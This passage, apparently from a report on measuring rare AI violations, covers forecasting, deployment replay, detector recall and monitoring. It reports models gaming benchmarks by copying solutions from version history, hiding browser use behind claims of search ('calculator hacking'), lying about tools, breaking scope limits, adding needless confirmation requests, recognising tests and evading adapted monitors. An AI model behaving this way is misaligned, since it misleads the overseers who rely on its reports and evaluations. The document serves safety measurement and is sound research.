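This penalty also encourages someone who is unsure of the rate to report its average, which determines the expected number of violations. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be one or 100 per million. Reporting the average, 50.5 per million, gives the lowest expected Itakura–Saito loss. Reporting ten per million gives the lowest expected squared error in logarithms, but it would lead the developer to expect only about a fifth as many violations.

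An estimate of zero makes the Itakura–Saito loss infinite, which is why Wu and Hilton had to adjust their results. Parulekar and Liu replaced it with a family of penalties:

∫ (t − p) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = q.

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. When ε is zero, an α of 1.5 gives the same penalty to an estimate ten times too low as to one ten times too high, and an α of 2 gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. A lower α penalises overestimates more, which might suit a test for misfiled newsletters.

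Which method performed better depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting inside activations beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it in the two-layer model. At α = 2, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. A cautious auditor might therefore prefer Quadratic Logit Decomposition despite its greater bias, but it overestimates the rarest events most, which could draw effort away from more likely violations.

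## Can violations in deployment be predicted from a much smaller test?

Developers can forecast violations from a much smaller test, though some forecasts are badly wrong. Extrapolation measures how close each test prompt comes to causing a violation and extends the trend to rarer prompts. It can predict violations too rare to appear in the test, but it fails when real use includes a kind of prompt that the test lacked. In replay, developers give a new model real conversations before its release and count the violations. The estimates are typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but replay can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

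### Extending the trend of the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses each test prompt's probability of eliciting a given behavior to forecast how risky the worst prompt in a large deployment will be.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least one in a million, and the single riskiest prompt, which is the top 0.1%, has a probability of one in 10,000. Between these two points, the negative natural logarithm of the probability falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the developer can forecast the risk of prompts too rare to appear in the test.

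| Prompts | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore produce a violation about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test came near that.

Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten riskiest prompts. They give each prompt a score,

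ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as the elicitation probability p rises. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.

Setting the share to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of values above a high threshold falls in a straight line as the threshold rises. The theory doesn't require elicitation scores to be of the Gumbel type. Jones and colleagues expected them to be, by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, and then checked whether the forecasts worked.

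### How accurate the extrapolations were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They computed the probability that each of four Claude models would respond with a specific harmful sentence. This computation doesn't require sampling answers. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

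The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The share was 86% for forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900. But the average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

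Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. According to Schwarzer and Niekum, the straight line tends to overestimate risk because the method treats the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts as roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt. By luck, it is sometimes a one-in-10,000 prompt, and on a logarithmic scale it is on average about a one-in-1,800 prompt. Treating it as more common than it is makes the risk appear to rise too quickly.

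Because the line depends on only ten prompts, chance strongly affects the forecast. In the example above, if the riskiest test prompt had a probability of one in 20,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.6%. At one in 5,000, it would rise to 3.9%. Longer tests reduce the average error, which fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000.

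A model can give the same harmful information in many different words, so Jones and colleagues also looked beyond single sentences. They sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing a key piece of harmful information. The average prediction error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but these probabilities were much higher than those of single sentences, which leaves less room for large errors on a logarithmic scale. When no test prompt exceeded 50% but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

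Sampling hundreds of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, which the more efficient estimates described earlier could reduce. Angell and colleagues used their method to forecast the risk of unseen prompts from 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests. Parulekar and Liu suggest a similar use for their method.

Jones and colleagues forecast at most about three orders of magnitude beyond the size of their test. Going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six, and checking the result in advance would be too expensive. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, so their results don't show what happens when users start asking for different things.

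### When the test lacks a rare kind of prompt

Extrapolation can fail even when the test prompts come from the right source. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

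The paper attributes such errors partly to rare kinds of prompt. In one of its experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were especially effective attacks. A random test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test contains none, its ten riskiest prompts show how risk rises among ordinary prompts but provide no information about the attacks.

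An email assistant could have the same problem. Its risk of deleting something without approval might rise steadily from newsletters to receipts to invoices, then jump for contracts in a file format that one message in 50,000 uses. A test of 1,000 messages will almost certainly miss that format. Fitting the line better might not help, because the other messages' scores may contain no information about the format.

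### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that represents deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it.

This was tested on the password task and on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without stepping into traps. The table gives the factor by which each method reduced the squared forecast error on new tasks. Direct safety training lowers the risk itself and does not take the forecast into account. Calibration corrects the forecasts afterwards, using errors on the training tasks.

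| | Password task | Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Direct safety training | Below 6 | 15 |
| Training for forecasts | About 60 | 14 |
| Direct safety training, with calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for forecasts, with calibration | About 75 | 52 |

Training for forecasts had a clear advantage on the password task. With the traps, it did no better than direct safety training until the researchers added calibration.

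A model can become more forecastable without becoming safer. A model that revealed the password to everyone would be perfectly forecastable. When Schwarzer and Niekum placed no restriction on how training could reduce the squared error, the error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

The main method therefore blocks any adjustment that would work by raising a prompt's risk. With this restriction, the highest chance of a leak fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with direct safety training. So the safety gain depended on the restriction, and direct training could achieve a similar gain while improving the forecast much less.

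They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the total squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training against a risk score can also make the score misleading. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have lowered it by revealing the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before this training and another 8,064 after it. The original model revealed the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of those it did so only after the first token. The trained model never revealed it. If the replies were independent, the 95% upper bound on the trained model's leak rate would be about 0.04%.

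An accurate forecast can still make a deployment safer, because a developer who learns that the worst prompt will probably cause a violation can delay the release. But all the trained language models had at most eight billion parameters, far fewer than leading models are thought to have, and the researchers measured risk by a single token. We don't yet know whether the training would work for violations that unfold over many actions.

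### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has taken a different approach, which it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
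2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Another model grades every reply for each known kind. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast, and the researchers freeze both the forecast and the grading instructions.
5. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

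The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and false claims about using tools. It covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcome. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They replaced it on 20 April, after improving the simulation but before anyone on the team had looked at the results.

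The same steps are harder to apply to an agent, because its next action depends on what its tools return. Letting an unreleased email assistant act on real inboxes could cause the deletions the test is meant to forecast. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

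### How accurate the replay forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

Replay was good at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases, and replay predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7. In three of its six misses, that test had found no violations by either model, so it gave no direction.

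A developer could also forecast by reusing the previous model's rates. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Replay was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but a developer can't know before release which behaviours those will be.

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

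| Behaviour | Previous model's rate | Replay forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that the rate of this behavior would fall, but it tripled, and the forecast was 21 times too low.

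To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. Because the users' requests were the same, any difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that their software generated replies differently from the public product, and they say they have since fixed this.

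Changes in user behaviour also limit how accurate the forecasts can be. For a typical category, the violation rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions during those weeks may explain part of this.

OpenAI says replay can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a million replays would have only about a 10% chance of including a case.

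### Why models recognise ordinary tests

A test is misleading if the model recognises it and behaves better than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own conversations came from real use or a test. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. In six groups of ordinary tests, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations as tests.

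Most of the ordinary tests were recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or instructions to write a program in a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation lacks most of these clues because a real person wrote the user's messages. GPT-5.2 misclassified few real conversations as tests, and most of those involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

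A model that can identify tests when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched its reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. They found such statements in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals), but only 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones.

More recent results are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a replay, with simulated tools, of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original records, which came from several models, was 0.76%. Astra and Sol worked on the same tasks, so the gap between them probably comes more from differences between the models than from the realism of the test.

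The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes it less likely that Astra appeared better only because it recognised the test, but the check misses any awareness that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research separately tested Astra with scenarios designed to provoke deception, and found that it showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

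### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside auditors can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method with about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. By the rule of three, a behaviour must occur at a rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing in a sample that size.

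Forecasts from public data were less accurate but still useful. In the comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.44-fold with the public WildChat data and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

For six behaviours linked to tool use, such as lying about a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the rest. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble the long tasks that people now give to agents.

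Outside auditors usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader increased the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error grew more for behaviour that depends on what the model was thinking, and it roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appear in a ranking from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two rankings disagree on the order of only 2 of the 55 pairs. This could mean that we can learn something about rare, serious failures from ordinary conversations. But common faults, such as making things up, may dominate both scores, in which case we could learn little about rare violations from the agreement.

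### Combining the methods, and what they both miss

Suppose an email assistant deletes something without approval in one of every million tasks. A replay of 200,000 tasks has only an 18% chance of including such a deletion. Extrapolation could still produce a forecast, because some tasks may have a measurable chance of ending in an unapproved deletion even if none did. But extrapolation needs test prompts that resemble real use, and the prompts in Jones and colleagues' experiments came from a language model.

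Replay can supply realistic prompts. A developer could sample many answers to each replayed conversation, estimate the elicitation probabilities and extrapolate the trend. Another option, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions, is to choose the conversations by importance sampling. Either approach would let replay predict rarer violations, but a flaw in the simulation like the one behind the calculator-hacking error would carry over into the forecast.

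Combining the methods wouldn't help with new uses. If the next version of the email assistant can sign contracts, no earlier conversation will contain a request to sign one, and the trend among requests to file or delete messages may not apply to signing. News events and new tools can also change what people ask. Attackers adapt their prompts to the model, so the prompts they send after release may differ from any the developer has seen.

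Researchers must also define a violation before they can estimate its probability by extrapolation. Replay, by contrast, includes a search for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. But calculator hacking was unusually common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find rarer behaviours. For GPT-5.4, they searched real conversations after release and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They conclude that none occurred at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more, assuming the search detects anything that appears at least ten times in the sample.

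## How can anyone know what share of violations a detector catches?

Reviewers can check a detector's alarms one by one, but measuring its recall means finding violations that raised no alarm. They can sample the unflagged actions, plant known violations and count how many the detector catches, or compare the findings of two detectors. When violations are very rare, sampling can confirm high recall only if reviewers read most of the actions. Planting and comparing take far less work, but both overstate recall if the detectors always miss some kind of violation.

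### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an email assistant takes a million actions, 10 of which are violations. A detector with 90% recall catches nine. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless actions, it produces about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is a violation by

recall / false alarm rate = 0.9 / 0.001 = 900.

The odds that a randomly chosen action is a violation are about 1 to 100,000, and an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 111. For half of the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

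Published precision figures often look much better because the tests contain so many violations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that caught 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms on 120 harmless runs, which gives a precision of 95.5%. If only one run in 1,000 contained a violation and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 2%. A weaker detector can be almost useless. One AI judge tested in *SafetyDrift* (2026) caught 52.6% of the violating runs but also flagged 38.2% of the safe ones, so an alarm multiplied the odds of a violation by only 1.4.

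In the email assistant example, the false alarms are manageable, since a small team could read all 1,009 alarms in a few days. The tenth violation is harder to find because it lies somewhere among the 999,000 actions that raised no alarm.

### Sampling the unflagged actions

Suppose reviewers check every alarm and confirm nine violations, then read 3,000 randomly chosen actions from the roughly one million that were not flagged and find no violations. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged actions, or about 1,000, could still be violations. The detector's recall could therefore be anywhere from 0.9% (9 of 1,009) to 100%.

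To confirm 90% recall, the reviewers have to show that the detector missed at most one violation. Suppose it actually missed two, and the reviewers read a random share f of the unflagged actions. The chance that they find neither is (1 − f)². Setting this to 5% gives

f = 1 − √0.05 = 0.78.

They must therefore read about 78% of the unflagged actions, or 775,000, and find no violations. In general, ruling out k or more missed violations requires reading a share 1 − 0.05^(1/k) of the unflagged actions and finding none.

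| Missed violations to rule out | Share to read | Actions to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 100 or more | 3% | 29,500 |
| 10 or more | 26% | 259,000 |
| 2 or more | 78% | 775,000 |
| Any | 95% | 949,000 |

In the last two rows, sampling is practically the same as checking every action, because a reviewer who has to read 78% of the actions might as well read them all.

Sampling works much better when violations are common. If the assistant had committed 10,000 violations and the detector had caught 9,000, a sample of 20,000 unflagged actions would contain about 20 of the 1,000 missed violations, enough to estimate recall to within about four percentage points.

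### Checking the discard pile in litigation

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for decades. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and may have millions to search. Software or keyword searches select the documents that look relevant, and the rest go into a discard pile that nobody reads in full.

Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, describe a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which experienced lawyers overestimated the recall of their keyword searches. The lawyers believed they were finding at least 75% of the relevant documents, but they were finding only about 20%.

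Reading a random sample of the discarded documents is now standard practice. The share of discarded documents that are relevant is called elusion, and it is easy to misread. Ahmadia and colleagues give an example with 500,000 documents, of which about 10,000 are relevant. The review selects 8,500 as relevant and discards the other 491,500. Lawyers read 1,500 of the discarded documents and find 10 that are relevant, so the elusion is 0.67%.

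An estimated 0.67% of the discard pile is relevant. That is about 3,300 documents, a third of all the relevant ones, so the estimated recall is 67%, not the 99.3% that the small percentage might suggest. With just 10 relevant documents in the sample, the 95% interval runs from 41% to 83%. This interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if the total of 10,000 relevant documents were known, but that total was also estimated from a sample.

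Ahmadia and colleagues say that a sample must contain about 385 relevant documents to estimate recall to within five percentage points. If ten in every million actions are violations, a random sample would need about 38 million actions to contain 385 of them.

A patent dispute decided in July 2023 shows the uses and limits of a discard sample. Deal Genius, one of the companies, read 2,397 discarded documents and found two relevant ones. The pile eventually held 662,502 documents, so the sample implies that the search had missed about 550 relevant ones, with a 95% interval of roughly 70 to 2,000. The other company then proposed a new search term, which found 28 more documents, all relevant and none in the sample.

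Favro, the official the court had appointed to settle the dispute in *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, thought this raised questions about the reliability of the test. He ordered Deal Genius to review the results of another search, which was reasonable because that search had returned only 50 documents. But the 28 documents are poor evidence against the sample. The sample covered about 0.4% of the pile, so it had an 89% chance of containing none of them, and its two hits already suggested that hundreds of documents had been missed. A random sample can show roughly how many documents were missed, but a targeted search is better for finding them.

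The sample size was probably customary. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among litigators on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of at most two percentage points. In a pile of 662,502 documents, two percentage points is about 13,000, so a sample with that margin gives little information about whether hundreds are missing.

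Repeating the test can also mislead. Some teams sample the discard pile, resume the search if they find anything relevant, and stop when a sample contains nothing relevant. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, explain that this biases the result, because each new sample is another chance to miss the remaining relevant items by luck. Suppose 0.1% of an assistant's unflagged actions are violations, and the repairs between tests barely change that rate. A single sample of 3,000 actions has a 5% chance of containing no violations. With ten such samples, the chance that at least one contains none rises to 40%.

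The remedy is to fix the stopping point in advance. A team can set aside 30 randomly chosen relevant documents and search until it has found 28 of them. Lewis and colleagues show that the team can then be 95% confident that it has found at least 80% of all the relevant documents. Stopping at 24 of the 30, which is exactly 80%, would not give that level of confidence.

### Reading everything can still miss violations

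These calculations assume that a reviewer recognises every violation they see. People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

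Training doesn't remove the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that radiologists and airport security officers are susceptible to it too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of cases with a target well below 1% in cancer and baggage screening. Among the assistant's unflagged actions, the share that are violations would be one in a million.

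If a reviewer misses 30% of the violations they read, even having them read every unflagged action is not enough to confirm 90% recall. If the detector missed two violations, the chance that the reviewer overlooks both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, which is above the 5% limit. A second reviewer would solve this if the two made independent mistakes, but both may overlook the same subtle cases.

Wolfe's group tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. This method also increased false alarms.

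### Planting violations

Instead of looking for missed violations, a developer can insert known ones among the ordinary actions and count how many the detector catches. If it catches all 60 of 60, the 95% lower bound on its recall is

0.05^(1/60) = 95.1%.

A single miss would lower the bound to about 92%. This method takes far less work than reading 775,000 actions, and it works no matter how rare the real violations are.

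But the bound applies only to violations like the planted ones. Lewis and colleagues use the same arithmetic, but their known documents are a random sample of the real relevant documents, so their result applies to all relevant documents. Planted violations include only the kinds that somebody thought of. Suppose 80% of real violations resemble the planted ones, and the detector catches all of those but only 10% of the rest. Its true recall is then 82%, and planting another 1,000 violations of the same kind would not reveal this.

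Recall can vary a lot between kinds of violation. The agent monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* caught 38 of 40 violations that consisted of a single forbidden action, but only 69 of 80 in which several actions that each looked acceptable alone broke the rule together. Its recall fell to 75.0% when the researchers used attacks adapted to the monitor, and to 63.8% when they hid part of the agent's activity from it. A developer who planted only single forbidden actions to test the monitor would have overestimated how well it catches other kinds of violation.

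The number of planted violations also affects measured recall. People may catch a larger share of violations when violations are more common, so a test with many planted ones may overestimate their recall in ordinary work. Crowding can have the opposite effect on AI detectors. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested how well language models find security flaws in computer programs. Llama-3.3-70B found 94.4% of the flaws when each file contained one, but 46.4% when each contained nine. A test with violations packed close together could therefore underestimate a model's recall if violations usually occur one at a time in its ordinary work.

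Planted cases can also keep human reviewers alert, though they may not be the best way. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with planted cases caught no more cancers than having two people read each image.

### Comparing two detectors

Suppose two detectors check the same actions, and reviewers confirm their alarms. The first detector found eight violations and the second found six, including four that the first had also found. The second detector therefore caught four of the eight violations known from the first, which suggests a recall of 50%. If its six finds are half of all the violations, the total is

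8 × 6 / 4 = 12.

The two detectors found 10 different violations between them, so they probably missed two. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many reappear in a second catch. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes how software engineers have long used it to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a program.

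With counts this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. It would have been 16 if the detectors had shared three violations instead of four, and 9.6 if they had shared five. False alarms also distort the estimate. If two of the first detector's eight finds were false alarms that the second did not share, the correct estimate would be 6 × 6 / 4 = 9.

A blind spot shared by both detectors is more serious. If there are eight further violations that neither can recognise, the true total is 20, but the estimate is still 12. The pair then appears to have caught 83% of the violations when it has caught 50%.

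Even a partial overlap in what two detectors miss can make capture-recapture greatly underestimate the number of missed violations. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured this overlap for detectors of AI-written text. On one benchmark, the correlation between misses was 0.27 for two detectors from different developers and 0.43 for two from the same developer. If two detectors each have 80% recall and their misses have a correlation of 0.43, together they will find about 89 of 100 violations. Capture-recapture will then estimate a total of about 90, which implies that the detectors missed about one violation when they actually missed about 11.

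Two detectors may miss the same violations because both lack the same information. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a detector's recall fell from 100% to 40% when researchers removed the labels recording each item's scope. Another detector without those labels would probably have missed many of the same violations.

The best pairs therefore rely on different kinds of evidence, as a camera on a school bus and a robotaxi's own recordings do. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested how much this matters by replaying recorded sessions of AI agents and interrupting the software that collected two activity logs. He then used capture-recapture to estimate how many actions the agents had taken, including those missing from both logs. A detector that reads only the logs cannot catch a violation that neither recorded.

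One version compared the logs with the final state of the simulated office, including which records had changed and which messages had been sent. Its 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. When the estimates used only the two logs, the interval contained the true number in just 10 runs, because the same interruption had removed the same actions from both logs. Those estimates were too low by an average of 54 actions, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

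Theodoro found that nothing in the estimates showed when they were wrong. In one simulation, the logs were 20% more likely to lose the actions that left no trace in the final state. The interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time but was hardly wider than before. Users of the method must therefore judge from the system's design whether its detectors fail independently.

### What a mechanical check missed

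*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a simple detector can miss. The team, from the security company dreadnode, gave eight AI models 30 simulated security tests, in which an agent tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. The instructions set limits, such as not changing the ownership of any ticket in a helpdesk system. Each agent had to retrieve a secret code that it could reach only by breaking those limits, so an agent that handed in the code had certainly committed a violation.

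This mechanical check found violations in 227 of 1,440 runs. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, then read the records of the other 1,213 and flagged 331. The mechanical check had therefore missed 59% of the 558 violations found by the two methods combined. In 46 of the 331 missed runs, the agent had obtained the code but not handed it in. In the other 285, it had broken the limits without obtaining the code, for instance because the system blocked its request.

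The total of 558 depends on the judge's accuracy. One expert labelled 50 of the runs that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed, without knowing the judge's verdicts. The expert found violations in 36 of the 50 flagged runs (72%). If that rate applies to all 331 flagged runs, about 238 were real violations, and the mechanical check missed 238 of 465 violations, or 51%.

The expert found no violations in a sample of 50 runs that the judge had passed, and Caldwell and colleagues report this as a recall of 100%. But the judge passed 882 runs in all, and finding no violations in 50 of them is consistent with about 50 violations among the 882. If there were 50, the judge would have caught 238 of 288 violations, or 83%. The audit shows that the judge missed far fewer violations than the mechanical check, but not that it caught them all.

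Some of the judge's errors may come from ambiguity in the rules. Five people labelled another 100 runs, and all five agreed on only 68. A detector has no definite recall until people agree on what breaks the rule. The judge flagged all 74 runs that most of the labellers considered violations, and nine of the other 26. In eight of those nine, at least one person had also seen a violation. The researchers had access to these runs while developing the judge, so this was not an independent test.

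### Finding violations that nobody listed

Developers can plant only the violations they have thought of, and a judge may excuse behaviour it wasn't told to look for. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge a coding agent that was searching a project's version history, where it could copy the official solution to its task. Claude called this "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

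OpenAI looks for unlisted violations in how users respond. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes the method:

1. An AI judge searches past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse.
2. It considers whether ChatGPT did something wrong that could explain the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. AI models group the explanations to reveal recurring problems.

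In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete cells or whole rows. Without checking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost all the data. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background and gave delivery times, then admitted hours later that it couldn't do the work. The judge can spot such failures more easily in hindsight because the user's later messages show what happened.

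Sheahan found that conversations in which the mood got worse were about twice as likely as others to violate the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. That helps reviewers decide where to look, but checking only those conversations would miss most violations. For example, if the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, they would account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations.

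The method is also likely to miss violations that please the user or harm somebody else. In one conversation, ChatGPT helped write a message pressing another person for a gift card, possibly as part of a scam. The judge flagged the conversation only because it took the distress described in the message for the user's own. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch.

Hodoscope, the tool built by Zhong and colleagues, analyses agents' actions rather than users' reactions. It summarises each action, places similar ones close together on a map, and highlights areas where one group of agents is unusually active. A person then reads a few of the highlighted actions and decides whether anything is wrong.

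When the researchers compared several models on Commit0, a programming benchmark, the map highlighted a cluster of actions by MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been copying deleted code from the project's history. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. Across three benchmarks, reviewers following the tool's suggested order would reach a violation within about four actions on average, 6 to 23 times sooner than if they read actions at random.

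Comparing groups can't reveal a violation that every group commits equally often. The violations in these tests were also fairly common. On one benchmark, the agent searched the version history in 2% of its actions, and reading actions at random would have turned up a violation after about 29. Zhong and colleagues did not test the tool on violations as rare as ten in a million actions.

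## Can rare violations be trained away or made impossible?

Training can make violations much rarer, and blocking or proof can make some of them impossible, but none of these methods prevents every violation. Training on known failures may not help with inputs that nobody has searched for failures. Training with a limit on violations still allows them up to that limit. Checking each action against written rules misses violations that their wording doesn't cover, and a mathematical proof holds only for a defined set of inputs and a precisely stated rule.

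### Finding failures and training on them

Ordinary training neglects rare failures because it minimises the average error. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs on which the system fails, and developers then train it on those inputs. The ideal version would minimise the worst error that the search could find:

min over θ of [ max over x in S of loss(θ, x) ].

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, x is an input, and S is the set of inputs searched. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a similar idea when they favoured mazes where their mouse fell furthest short. The result depends heavily on S, because training on the failures found there may not prevent failures elsewhere.

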